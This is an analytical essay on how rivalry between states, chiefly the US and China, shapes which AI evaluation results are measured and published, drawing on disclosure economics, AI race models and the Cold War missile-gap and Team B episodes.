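# How rivalry between states affects what is measured and published about AI capability

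## How a true result can mislead, and who gains when it does

Governments have come to treat artificial intelligence as a contest between states, above all the United States and China, and test results are much of the evidence for who is ahead. Developers publish scores when they release a model. Government bodies publish results too, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing unit, which has reported on Chinese models, and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). These scores are technical measurements, but ministers, investors, allies and the rival state also read them as news about the contest, so the people who run a test or release its result may gain or lose by how it comes out. This problem is older than AI. In the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, American estimates of Soviet missiles far exceeded the number that existed.

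An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how safely it behaves. Many evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, a benchmark might consist of several hundred software bugs, and the score would be the share that the model fixes. The model usually runs within a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, prompts and a budget of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). The same model can score much higher with a better scaffold. A score of 60 per cent also means little without another score to compare it with, and the model or system that supplies this other score is called the comparator.

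A true result can mislead through selective framing, in which every number is right but the choice, comparison or order of results leads the audience to a false or one-sided conclusion. Selective framing differs from fabrication, the cruder practice of inventing or altering a number, and from honest errors by testers, such as a faulty task or a wrong setting. Sometimes a sound result, fairly presented, also happens to suit whoever publishes it. These four cases can look alike from outside, and knowing the publisher's motive does not settle which has occurred.

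### Four places where a true number can mislead

A model may be strong in mathematics and weak at finding security flaws, or fluent in Chinese and mediocre in English, so the tester's choice of tasks determines which ability will represent the model as a whole. The choice of scaffold also affects the result. A tester who builds a scaffold around a domestic model and then runs a foreign model in it has treated both the same way but may still have put the foreign one at a disadvantage.

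The choice of which models to compare leaves as much room to mislead. A developer can compare its new model with a rival's model from last year, or with the rival's cheapest. It can compare only with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and leave out closed models that score higher. A government can compare its country's best model, which may not yet be on sale, with the best model the other country has released.

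Headlines can describe the same lead in test scores in several ways that are all true but leave very different impressions. Suppose one country's model solves 90 tasks in 100 and another country's solves 80. The first model leads by 10 points, solves 12.5 per cent more tasks and fails half as often. If the first country already had a model that solved 80 tasks seven months earlier, the second country is seven months behind. The difference in points is a score gap, and the difference in months is a time gap.

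Whoever holds a result decides whether and when to publish it. A report can appear the week before a vote on export controls, after the rival has replaced the model tested, or never. Outsiders find this decision the hardest to check because they can't examine a result that nobody released.

### Five results out of twenty

Choosing which benchmarks to report can make one model look better than another even when the two are equally able. If two such models are tested on 20 benchmarks, and the differences between their scores are independent and normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 5 points, about two thirds of the differences will be within 5 points of zero. The average of all 20 differences will usually be within 2 points of zero.

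Now suppose the developer of one model publishes only the five best of its 20 results. The five largest of 20 draws from a normal distribution lie, on average, 1.21 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 5 points, that gives an apparent lead of about 6 points between models that are equally good.

The lead would also pass an ordinary significance test. A reader who mistook the five benchmarks for a random sample would compute a standard error of 2.2 points, find the lead 2.7 standard errors from zero, and conclude that chance produces so large a gap less than once in a hundred times. The other developer can report the five benchmarks at the opposite end of the same list and announce a 6-point lead of its own. Selecting the best ten of the 20 results still gives a lead of nearly 4 points. A model that is truly 3 points worse on average comes out about 3 points ahead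 on its best five.

The example treats the differences in scores as pure noise, but in practice they partly reflect differences in ability. If one model is better at programming and the other at law, choosing five benchmarks means judging which abilities matter, and that judgement may be defensible. A team can also select favourable benchmarks unintentionally. If it spent a year improving its model's programming, it will naturally test programming and find that the model does well.

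### Who wants to look strong, and who weak

A government may want its country to look ahead in AI or to look behind, and two of its ministries may want opposite results at the same time. If the country looks ahead, the government gains prestige and can cite the lead as proof that its policy works, and the country's firms sell more abroad. If the country looks behind, or only just ahead, the government has a better case for larger budgets, lighter rules on its own developers and tighter export controls against the rival.

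States in earlier weapons races have both revealed and concealed their capabilities. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites the American and Soviet hydrogen-bomb tests of 1952 and 1953 as cases in which a state may want rivals to see what it can do, to deter them. South Africa assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990, but refused to conduct public tests. Its rivals did not know how far behind they were, and no regional race followed.

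Firms face a similar choice. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) models rival firms in a research race. Its review of earlier work lists several reasons to reveal progress: to signal strength and commitment, to push risk-averse competitors out, or to establish "prior art" against a later patent. The drawback is that disclosure also passes knowledge to the opponent.

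In AI the interests run roughly as follows.

| Who | Reasons to make its own side look strong | Reasons to make its own side look weak, or the rival strong |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Prestige, exports, proof that current policy works | Budgets, deregulation, tighter export controls |
| Developer in the leading country | Customers, investors, recruits | Public support, lighter rules, limits on foreign competitors |
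| Chip seller | Demand for its newest chips at home | A rival that keeps pace anyway makes a case for lifting controls on sales |
| Developer under sanctions | Users abroad, capital, proof that controls have failed | Fear of tighter controls, or of questions about its chips and training data |
| Government test body | Standing as a national asset | A serious threat justifies its budget and its access to models |

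The same finding can support opposite policies. If a study finds that a rival state has nearly caught up, an official who wants tighter export controls on chips can cite it as evidence that the lead is in danger, and a chip seller who wants the controls removed can cite it as evidence that they have not worked. The finding a government prefers can also change once it imposes controls. It can justify introducing them by showing that the rival is close, but afterwards it can defend them more easily if the rival is far behind.

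These motives are not evidence that anyone acted on them. A testing body that benefits from reporting a serious threat may still have found a real one.

### When silence counts as bad news

Economists worked out in the early 1980s that an audience should assume the worst when an interested party withholds information. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of boxes that each hold from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may be vague about it, but may not lie. If the seller writes "at least six apples" on the label, buyers should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because with seven the seller would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, they should conclude that the box is empty. In this example, the seller foresees these conclusions and writes the true number.

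*Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford teaching notes by Smith, shows the same logic among students with grade averages spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. Suppose only those above 3.8 reveal their grades. The silent students then average 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 does better by revealing their grades. The students who are still silent average 2.45, so those between 2.45 and 2.9 reveal theirs as well. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the very worst students have nothing to gain.

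Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves the result for a salesman who can withhold any of his data but cannot misreport it. Because he can always show everything, he will choose a vaguer report only if it leaves the buyer's estimate of quality at least as high as the full data would. But a rational buyer's estimates are right on average over all the data the salesman might hold, so the vaguer reports he chooses cannot raise the estimate on average. Since they never lower it either, they never change it, and the salesman gains nothing by withholding data that matters to the buyer.

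If this argument held for AI, compulsory publication would be unnecessary, because readers would assume the worst about any missing score, and developers and governments would publish to escape the suspicion. But the argument holds only if publication has no drawbacks for the publisher and outsiders can check the claim. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can verify, with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world. A benchmark score published with a full account of the scaffold resembles the diamond's weight, whereas a claim to have "the world's most capable model" is much closer to the doctor's boast.

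Milgrom also considers a case close to the example of the 20 benchmarks, in which the buyer can take in only *k* of the *N* results. In one equilibrium, the salesman always reports the *k* most favourable results, and the buyer assumes that each missing result is no better than the worst one shown. Suppose a reader sees the best five of 20 results, and the fifth shows a lead of about 3.7 points. A reader who knows how the differences scatter will expect the other 15 to average about minus 2, which brings the overall lead back to zero. To make this correction, the reader must know that there were 20 results. Milgrom mentions that the buyer may be unable to verify *N*, but leaves that case for others to explore.

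Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not hurt their firm's earnings. One explanation, which Smith formalizes, is that outsiders cannot tell whether a manager has any information. A manager with no information cannot prove it, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and seem to have none.

Suppose possible scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and outsiders think it equally likely that a developer ran the test and that it did not. In the equilibrium Smith describes, the developer publishes any score above a threshold, which equals the score outsiders expect from a silent developer. Here the threshold is about 41, because the silent group includes both untested models, which average 50, and tested models that scored below 41. A developer that hides a score of 10 is therefore judged as if it had scored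 about 41. This harms developers that never ran the test, since readers lower their estimate of those models from 50 to 41. If outsiders think only one developer in ten has run the test, the threshold rises to almost 49, and nearly every below-average result stays hidden. If they think nine in ten have, it falls to 24.

AI evaluations fit Dye's case better than Grossman's. Outsiders seldom have a list of the tests that a developer or a ministry has run, so if a test was not announced and its result is not published, they cannot tell whether it was run at all.

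Silence is even weaker evidence of a bad result when publishing has a cost. In a model that Smith attributes to Verrecchia (1983), that cost is fixed. If scores are again spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the cost is worth 20 points, everyone below 40 keeps quiet. At a cost of 50 points or more, nobody publishes. The danger of sanctions, by contrast, grows with the score. Smith describes a model by Wagenhofer (1990) in which a third party can harm a firm that discloses, and is more likely to do so the better the news. In some equilibria of that model, the firm discloses only moderate results, so silence can conceal a very good result as well as a bad one.

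A Chinese laboratory that expects a strong result to bring tighter chip controls has a reason to hide it. So does an American developer whose model does alarmingly well on a test of cyberattack skills and who expects regulation to follow. A reader who applied Grossman's rule and took their silence as a sign of weakness would underrate both models. The incentive to hide a result also depends on whether disclosure would change how others respond. Smith reports that in Darrough and Stoughton's 1990 study of a firm facing a possible new competitor, the firm discloses fully when the competitor would probably enter anyway, but not when the competitor's decision depends on what the firm reveals. By analogy, a laboratory that regards new sanctions as certain has less reason to hide its strength than one that still hopes to avoid them.

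"Assume the worst" also works only if the audience knows which result the publisher fears. A salesman obviously fears a result that makes his product look bad. A ministry seeking a bigger budget fears a finding that the rival is weak, so its silence would suggest that the rival is further behind than people think. Silence from a ministry defending its record on export controls would suggest that the rival is stronger than people think, because that finding would make the controls look ineffective.

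*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory in a simple game between senders and receivers. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Even in this simple setting, many receivers were less sceptical about what was missing than the theory predicts, unless they got repeated feedback. Such feedback is scarce in AI, where outsiders rarely learn later what a developer held back.

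### What happens when rivals know where they stand

Formal models of technology races give only qualified support to the idea that better information is good, even though knowing each other's true position could keep both sides from racing against a lead that doesn't exist.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models several teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is capability minus safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI doesn't work, there is a disaster, worth 0 to everyone. Winning safely is worth 1, and seeing another team win safely is worth 1 minus *e*, where *e* stands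 for enmity. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is high, capability matters more for winning than reducing safety does.

The authors solve the game for three states of knowledge: teams know nobody's capability, not even their own; or they know only their own; or they know everyone's. For two teams, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Setting | Nobody's capability known | Only one's own known | Everyone's known |
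|---|---|---|---|
| Full enmity (*e* = 1), *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Full enmity (*e* = 1), *μ* = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| Half enmity (*e* = 0.5), *μ* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance of capability is safest in every case, which Armstrong and colleagues call the curse of too much information. When each team knows its own capability but not the others', only weak teams take risks, so a reckless team wins only if all the teams are weak. When everyone's capability is public, a strong leader also cuts corners if the runner-up is close behind, and this happens more often than all the teams being weak. The table's last row shows that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge where enmity and the weight of skill are both low.

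In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the highest score always wins. In that of Emery-Xu and colleagues, two states compete, and the one with the better net performance is only more likely to win. If *k* is a state's net performance, meaning its capability minus its safety, its chance of winning is e^(*mk*) divided by the sum of that term for both states, where e is about 2.718. The parameter *m* measures how decisive a lead is. At *m* = 0 the two states have equal chances, and as *m* grows without limit the leader's chance of winning approaches certainty, as in the Armstrong model. At *m* = 6 a state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 per cent of the time, and one with a lead of 0.5 wins about 95 per cent of the time.

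Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut to safety then greatly improves a state's odds of winning. Public knowledge of where states stand leads those far apart to compete less, but it leads those close together to cut safety to get ahead. In the high-enmity case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when *m*, the decisiveness of the race, is above 6, and less dangerous when *m* is below 6. The earlier warning against information therefore holds for races in which a small lead nearly determines the winner. Nobody has measured *m* for AI. The researchers suggest that states are more likely to believe a race is decisive when they are more confident that progress will be quick and predictable.

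One historical case illustrates each combination of how large the gap between rivals is and whether they can see it. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States knew it was narrowly behind, sped up its delayed satellite programme and reached orbit four months later. Where the gap is wide and public, as between the nuclear powers and most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the weaker states mostly do not race. South Africa's hidden nuclear programme is the example of a small gap that rivals could not see. These cases were chosen to illustrate the model, so they do not test it.

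Knowing what a rival is doing can matter as much as knowing how capable it is. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models competition between AI firms. In the model, firms that face a high risk of disaster relative to profits prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop. When they can monitor each other only imperfectly, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each side holds out for the other to quit.

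The models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu both assume that public information is true, and neither lets a state choose which facts the other side sees. The simpler model can still be used to work out the effect of a misleading result. At full enmity, when everyone's capability is public, the leader sets its safety equal to its lead, up to a maximum of 1. With a true lead of 0.6, the risk of disaster is 40 per cent. If selective test results convince the leader that its lead is only 0.3, it lowers its safety to 0.3 and the risk rises to 70 per cent, although nobody's capability has changed. Exaggerating the lead would reduce the risk if the leader were already certain to win, but in a race where luck plays a part, it could also leave a leader slower than it meant to be.

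## The missile gap and Team B: American estimates of Soviet weapons, 1957 to 1976

In the late 1950s American intelligence agencies had to estimate Soviet strength in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), rockets that could carry a nuclear warhead from the Soviet Union to the United States. They could barely observe these missiles. The agencies recorded their joint judgement in National Intelligence Estimates, secret reports that the CIA director submitted after agreeing the text with the State Department, the armed services and others. An agency that disagreed could put its own figures in a footnote. The government has since declassified the main estimates, with deletions, so anyone can check who predicted what.

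The agencies had recently made a similar mistake about aircraft. At an air display in 1955, the Soviet Union led observers to think it had many more jet bombers than it did. The next year a U-2, a high-altitude American spy plane, photographed the bombers at one Soviet base, and analysts used that count to estimate the numbers at other bases. But the entire fleet was at the photographed base. Fear of a "bomber gap" helped the US Air Force expand its own fleet to a peak of more than 2,500 aircraft. By 1960 further U-2 flights had shown that the gap did not exist.

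### Hundreds of missiles on paper

In August and September 1957 Soviet crews fired two large rockets from a new test range at Tyura Tam, and in October and November they launched the first two Sputnik satellites from there. Until then, American agencies had expected the first operational Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961. The CIA reported in its briefing notes *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* that the agencies had moved the date up to between mid-1958 and mid-1959.

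The CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957) gave the agencies' new forecast that December. The Soviet Union would probably have up to 10 prototype missiles by the new date, and could probably have 100 about a year later and 500 within two or at most three years. The forecast rested on four launches, two of which had carried satellites. The Joint Staff's deputy director for intelligence thought the other two were rehearsals for Sputnik rather than missile tests, and that the ICBM test programme had not started.

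In August 1958 the agencies delayed their forecast for the first ten Soviet missiles to 1959. The CIA (1959) later explained in a memorandum that Soviet crews had fired fewer test missiles than expected, with only three more successes since the previous December. The agencies barely changed their forecasts for larger forces, which were 100 missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or at the latest 1962. The State Department's Office of the Historian has published this estimate, *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*. In it, the agencies admit that they had no direct evidence that the Soviet Union was preparing to produce or deploy the missile.

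The intelligence agencies dropped the round numbers in February 1960. *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (Office of the Historian) predicted 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers in mid-1961 and 350 to 450 in mid-1963. The Air Force dissented and expected 640 in mid-1963 and 880 a year later. By August the agencies could not agree even on a range. *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* (Office of the Historian) instead set out three illustrative Soviet programmes and recorded which one each agency believed in. The CIA director chose the programme that led to 400 launchers by mid-1963, the Air Force chose the one that led to 700, and the Army and Navy chose the one that led to 200.

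The estimates then fell quickly. In May 1961, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) cut the CIA's own figure for that summer from 150 to between 50 and 100. The agencies adopted this range in June, in the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). Within weeks its drafters thought that this range was probably too high as well, according to a paper published by the Office of the Historian. In September the agencies issued *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, which the Office of the Historian has also published. With new evidence, including photographs from the Corona spy satellites, they now counted 10 to 25 launchers.

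The table shows each group's successive estimates for mid-1961. The figures from 1957 and 1958 count missiles with trained units at finished launch sites, and the later ones count either missiles on launchers or launchers ready to fire.

| Date of estimate | CIA or majority | Army and Navy | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Capacity for 100 to 500 | No separate figure | No separate figure |
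| August 1958 | Capacity for 100 to 500 | No separate figure | No separate figure |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 | About 140 | 185 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 | "A few" | At least 120 |
| September 1961, after satellite photographs | 10 to 25 | No dissent | About 50 |
| Actual number, from later research | 4 | | |

The CIA's forecast of August 1960 was therefore six to fifteen times the number that the agencies agreed on thirteen months later. The Army and Navy figure of 50, the lowest at the time, was still too high by at least a factor of two. Projections for mid-1963 also fell steeply. The Air Force lowered its projection from 700 in August 1960 to 550 in June 1961 and about 250 in September, while the majority ended at 75 to 125.

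### How capacity turned into a forecast

The agencies had chosen the figures of 10, 100 and 500 arbitrarily, to show how fast Soviet industry could produce missiles if its leaders wished. In a footnote to the 1958 estimate, they cautioned that the numbers "do not represent an estimate of probable Soviet requirements or stockpiles". But a careful reader could still have taken them as a prediction, because in December 1957 the agencies had defined a "substantial" ICBM capability as 500 missiles and written on the same page that the Soviet Union would seek a substantial capability as rapidly as possible. Together, the two statements implied that the Soviet Union would have 500 missiles as soon as its factories could build them.

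In 1960 the agencies tried a different method, estimating how many missiles Soviet planners would need to cripple the bases of Strategic Air Command, the American nuclear bomber force. The answer was 400 to 500 on launchers by mid-1961. The Soviet Union could reach that number only with a crash programme, and the agencies saw no sign of one, so they settled on the lower range of 140 to 200. When they repeated the calculation in August, the answers varied so much with the assumptions that the agencies stopped using it as a guide to Soviet goals. By then they had still not identified any ICBM unit in training, or any launch site apart from the test range.

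The agencies disagreed about what this lack of sightings meant. The Army's intelligence chief argued in August 1960 that much of the evidence consisted of "negative indications", and that dismissing these as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation". The Air Force replied in its June 1961 dissent that Soviet secrecy was extreme and that American intelligence had hardly covered large areas where missiles might be.

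Either argument could be sound, depending on how much of the country the cameras had covered. The June 1961 estimate implied 10 to 15 launch complexes. Suppose there were 12, scattered at random over the suitable territory. Photographs of a tenth of that territory would miss all 12 about 28 per cent of the time, so finding none would prove little. If the photographs covered half of it, that chance would fall to 1 in 4,096. By September 1961 the agencies believed they had good coverage of more than half of the most likely areas. They had found five confirmed or possible complexes, some still under construction, and many suspected sites were empty.

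The agencies also worked out why the Soviet force was so small. The first Soviet ICBM was powerful and reliable but too cumbersome to deploy in numbers, and crews could need as long as 20 hours to prepare it for launch. The agencies now believed that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few and wait for a smaller successor. American analysts may have judged Soviet industrial capacity correctly, but they failed to foresee that Soviet leaders would choose not to use it.

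### Khrushchev's boasts and Kennedy's campaign

Soviet leaders encouraged the mistake. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet premier, claimed that his factories were turning out long-range missiles like sausages, and in December 1958 the Soviet side announced that ICBMs were in mass production. These claims were false, which makes them fabrication rather than selective framing. They were plausible because earlier Soviet claims had been true. When the Soviet news agency TASS announced an ICBM test in August 1957, American analysts noted that past statements of this kind had generally rested on real performance, and Sputnik soon strengthened that view.

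Khrushchev's talk of overwhelming striking power also had some basis in the Soviet Union's medium-range missiles. In September 1961 American intelligence agencies estimated that it had 250 to 300 launchers for them, most within reach of Western Europe. His general boasts about rockets were therefore roughly accurate for Europe, but they greatly exaggerated the threat to the United States. They brought the Soviet Union prestige and gave the United States a reason to build missiles faster. By the autumn of 1961 the Americans had 57 operational ICBMs.

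Forecasts of Soviet missile numbers grew as they leaked to the press. In 1959 the columnist Joseph Alsop, citing classified intelligence, wrote that the Soviet Union might have 1,500 ICBMs by 1963, against 130 American ones. In January 1960, a week after the CIA director had briefed the National Security Council, the *Washington Post* reported that the council accepted that a gap existed and expected more than 1,000 Soviet missiles by 1963. In the estimate that the intelligence agencies completed that February, the highest forecast for mid-1963 was the Air Force's, at 800 missiles, with 640 of them on launchers. No other agency endorsed that forecast.

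John F. Kennedy, then a senator, used the phrase "missile gap" in August 1958 and made the gap a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. According to Robert McNamara, later his defence secretary, Kennedy got the Air Force's figures from Senator Stuart Symington, a former Secretary of the Air Force. President Eisenhower would not publish evidence from the secret U-2 flights to rebut Kennedy. He arranged briefings for him in July 1960 instead, but Kennedy continued to claim that there was a gap.

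The declassified estimates cast doubt on the popular claim that Eisenhower knew the gap was false and that Kennedy must have known it too after his briefings. Eisenhower had good grounds for suspicion, since no U-2 had photographed an operational site. But the official forecast at the time of Kennedy's briefings was 140 to 200 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961, well above the number that the United States turned out to have. Kennedy can fairly be accused of treating a disputed projection as fact and ignoring the lower figures, but the evidence that he knew the gap was false is weak, because the CIA itself did not know this in July 1960.

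### Ignorance, budgets and votes

Honest uncertainty explains most of the error. In February 1960 the Army and Navy expected about 140 missiles, and the Air Force, whose interests were opposed to theirs, expected 185. Both estimates were at least 115 above the September 1961 count, a much larger gap than the 45 missiles between them. The State Department's intelligence office, which had no missiles of its own to pay for, also leaned towards the high side in February 1960, August 1960 and June 1961. The agencies did well where they had good evidence. They had watched hundreds of shorter-range firings at the Kapustin Yar range, and they did not have to change their June 1961 figure for medium-range launchers after seeing the satellite photographs.

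Uncertainty alone, however, would have produced some guesses that were too low, and before 1961 none was. Part of the reason was the shared belief that the Soviet Union wanted a large force soon, and part was caution. The Army, the most sceptical service, doubted that any Soviet ICBM unit was operational at the start of 1960, yet it agreed that for planning purposes it was "prudent to assume" that one was.

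The ranking of the agencies' estimates suggests that service interest influenced them. The Air Force, which operated the American bombers and ICBMs, gave the highest figure for mid-1963 in every estimate from February 1960 to September 1961. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest whenever they offered one of their own. Air Force officers argued that Moscow wanted "decisive military superiority" and would never be content with deterrence alone, an argument that set no upper limit on the number of missiles. In September 1961, with photographs available, they still estimated about 50 launchers, twice the top of the majority's range. Nothing in the declassified texts suggests that they invented evidence. The Army and Navy had their own interest in low figures, which happened to be nearest the truth.

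Electoral advantage explains why so many Americans heard of the gap, but not why the agencies believed in it, since they had put the figure 500 in a secret document eight months before Kennedy first used the phrase "missile gap". The politicians who had gained from the story also helped to end it. In early 1961 McNamara and his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, examined the Corona photographs themselves and found none of the large launchers they had expected. In February McNamara told reporters that there was no gap, or that any gap favoured the United States. Four months later, the agencies' official estimate was still 50 to 100.

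The photographs ended the dispute because they gave all sides the same thing to count. President Johnson said in 1967 that space photography alone was worth ten times what the space programme had cost, because it had shown that the United States was building things it didn't need. But the photographs could not show what Soviet leaders intended to build next, and the Air Force continued to dissent on that question.

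### Team B takes up the question of intentions

After 1961, American estimates of the Soviet missile force went from too high to too low. *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, by the CIA's historians, acknowledges that projections from the 1960s failed to foresee how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed the American missile force. In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter, a professor at the University of Chicago, accused the CIA of underestimating Soviet deployments year after year. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, agreed. In August 1975 its chairman, the retired admiral George Anderson, asked President Ford to commission a "competitive analysis" of the official estimates.

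William Colby, the CIA director, put the board off with the unanimous support of the other agencies. The board tried again in April 1976, and Colby's successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), found that board members had helped to form the outside panels and had taken an active role in choosing their members. One panel studied Soviet defences against low-flying aircraft, a second studied the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and a third studied Soviet strategic objectives. "Team B" usually means the objectives panel, which the Harvard historian Richard Pipes led. Its members included Daniel Graham, a retired general, and its advisers included Paul Nitze and Paul Wolfowitz.

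The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), the report of Team B, states that the panel's members came from analysts "known to take a more somber view of the Soviet strategic threat" than the agencies did. They were to decide whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the official estimates allowed. They had at most twelve weeks, and acknowledged that their report suffered from the haste.

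Pipes and his colleagues argued that the agencies relied too heavily on hard data, such as photographs and intercepted signals, and neglected what Soviet leaders wrote and did. They said this led analysts into "mirror-imaging", the assumption that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. Americans saw nuclear war as mutual suicide, useful only as a threat, so the agencies supposed that Soviet leaders did too. Team B concluded that the Soviet leadership believed a nuclear war could be fought and won, sought superiority in every branch of arms, and remained committed to world domination. It warned that the danger might peak as early as 1980 to 1983.

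Mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival thinks as you do, is a real hazard, but correcting it can make the rival look less dangerous as well as more. In 1960 the agencies assumed that Soviet planners would calculate their needs much as an American target planner would, and their estimates included hundreds of missiles that did not exist. Team B discussed only cases in which it believed mirror-imaging had made the Soviet Union look weaker or milder.

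### Missile accuracy and the Backfire bomber

Team B also made claims about particular weapons, which later evidence could test. It argued that the agencies underestimated how quickly Soviet missiles were becoming more accurate. Accuracy mattered because American ICBMs stood in hardened underground silos, which only a near hit could destroy. For example, if a warhead destroys any silo within 300 metres, and half of all warheads land within 400 metres of the target, a single shot succeeds about 32 per cent of the time, on the usual assumption that misses scatter evenly in all directions. If half land within 220 metres, the success rate rises to about 72 per cent. A modest error in estimated accuracy can therefore change whether a surprise attack on the silos seems likely to succeed.

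American estimates in the late 1970s significantly overstated this accuracy. The Soviet Union did not decide to develop missiles accurate to about 220 metres until 1983, and it deployed them in 1988. In the meantime, American politicians and officials worried about a "window of vulnerability", a period in which Soviet missiles might destroy most American missiles on the ground. Podvig, in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), points out that the outcome of such an attack would have been highly uncertain and that the United States would still have had formidable forces to retaliate with. He concludes that even the theoretical ability to carry it out would probably have brought Moscow no tangible political gain.

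The agencies and Team B also disagreed about the range of the Backfire, a new Soviet bomber. The agencies classed it as an aircraft for use around the Soviet periphery, whereas Team B thought it could fly far enough to count as a strategic bomber able to attack the United States. This mattered for arms control because the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks dealt with strategic weapons. The Heritage Foundation's *The Soviet Backfire Bomber* gave the common threshold for a strategic bomber as an unrefuelled range of about 6,000 kilometres, but called this somewhat deceptive because an aircraft's range is not a fixed number. Both sides could therefore cite a defensible figure. Team B's forecast of perhaps 500 Backfires by early 1984 was easier to check against the actual number, which was 235.

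In anti-submarine warfare, Team B faced the same difficulty as the Air Force in 1961. It suspected that the Soviet Union was developing advanced ways to detect submarines but had little direct evidence, partly because the US Navy would not release its data. It insisted that the probability of such research was greater than zero, but that is true of almost anything and does not help a planner decide how much to spend. Anne Hessing Cahn, who worked at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in the late 1970s, later reviewed the panel's specific allegations about weapons and judged them all wrong.

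### What Team B's defenders reply

Defenders of the exercise rarely base their argument on the Backfire. In *Team B*, Pipes described an American doctrine under which nuclear weapons could only deter, because no one could win a nuclear war. He maintained that Soviet strategy was different, and said in 2003 that later evidence had proved this completely. The historian Derek Leebaert accepts that the report contained mistakes but argues that Russian sources have confirmed it on the key issues. The National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank, credits Team B in *From the Archives* (2025) with changing how the CIA assessed the Soviet threat. The institute believes that mirror-imaging and some of the other faults Team B identified still weaken American assessments of adversaries.

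Their argument has some force, but it combines two questions that the political scientist Richard Betts has separated. The first is how the Soviet military planned to fight a nuclear war. Its doctrine was plainly offensive, and almost nobody in the American debate denied this. The second is whether Soviet leaders were willing to start such a war or run a serious risk of it, and the evidence suggested that they strongly wished to avoid one. An army can train to strike first and win while its government does all it can to prevent the war. The agencies had described much the same combination in June 1961, when they wrote that Soviet leaders were using their missiles to intimidate but still regarded general nuclear war as a disaster for their own cause.

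The defenders' best evidence comes from the CIA. In 1976, before Team B began its review, the agency roughly doubled its estimate of Soviet defence spending in roubles. It raised its estimate of defence's share of Soviet national output from 6–8 per cent to 11–13 per cent. The revision supported the complaint that analysts had underestimated how much Soviet leaders would give up for military power, and it weakened the official view that economic limits would restrain them.

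Most of the increase, however, came from new information about prices. The CIA had learned that the weapons it already knew about cost the Soviet economy far more than it had thought; it had not found more of them. The revision made Soviet leaders look more determined and Soviet industry less efficient. Team B described a large, growing economy that could sustain a rapid build-up, but the CIA's historians now think the same military effort helped destroy the Soviet economy and, with it, the state.

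### Choosing the critics

The Senate committee approved of outside review in principle but objected to how the board had arranged it. It did not judge whose picture of the Soviet Union was right. It concluded that the choice of members for the objectives panel had "predetermined" the outcome, and that the agencies had made matters worse by sending relatively junior specialists to debate well-known and articulate opponents. Senator Gary Hart went further in a separate statement, calling the exercise little more than camouflage for an effort to force a bleaker estimate.

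The wording of the task weakened the result as much as the membership did. Suppose a panel of known pessimists would find "a good case" for ambitious Soviet aims 95 per cent of the time if the aims were ambitious and 80 per cent of the time if they were not. A reader who started at even odds should raise the probability only to 54 per cent after the panel said yes. The individual arguments may still be worth reading, but the verdict carries almost no information, because the people who chose the panel could have predicted it.

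The panels on air defence and missile accuracy worked better than the one on Soviet objectives. The committee described give-and-take between these two panels and the agencies' analysts, and judged the panels' contribution constructive. Their questions were narrower, and both sides could refer to the same tests and measurements. The panel on Soviet objectives and the analysts had little give-and-take on the broad issues, and more debate could not have settled their disagreement about what would count as evidence.

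Podvig reports that later American estimates adopted some of Team B's view of Soviet intentions, but the committee rejected a press claim that the panel had completely reversed the 1976 estimate. That claim reached the public because someone, whom the committee never identified, leaked details of the exercise against the orders of both Bush and the board's chairman. As in January 1960, newspaper readers got a garbled and one-sided account of a secret argument, and the officials on the other side could not answer without disclosing more.

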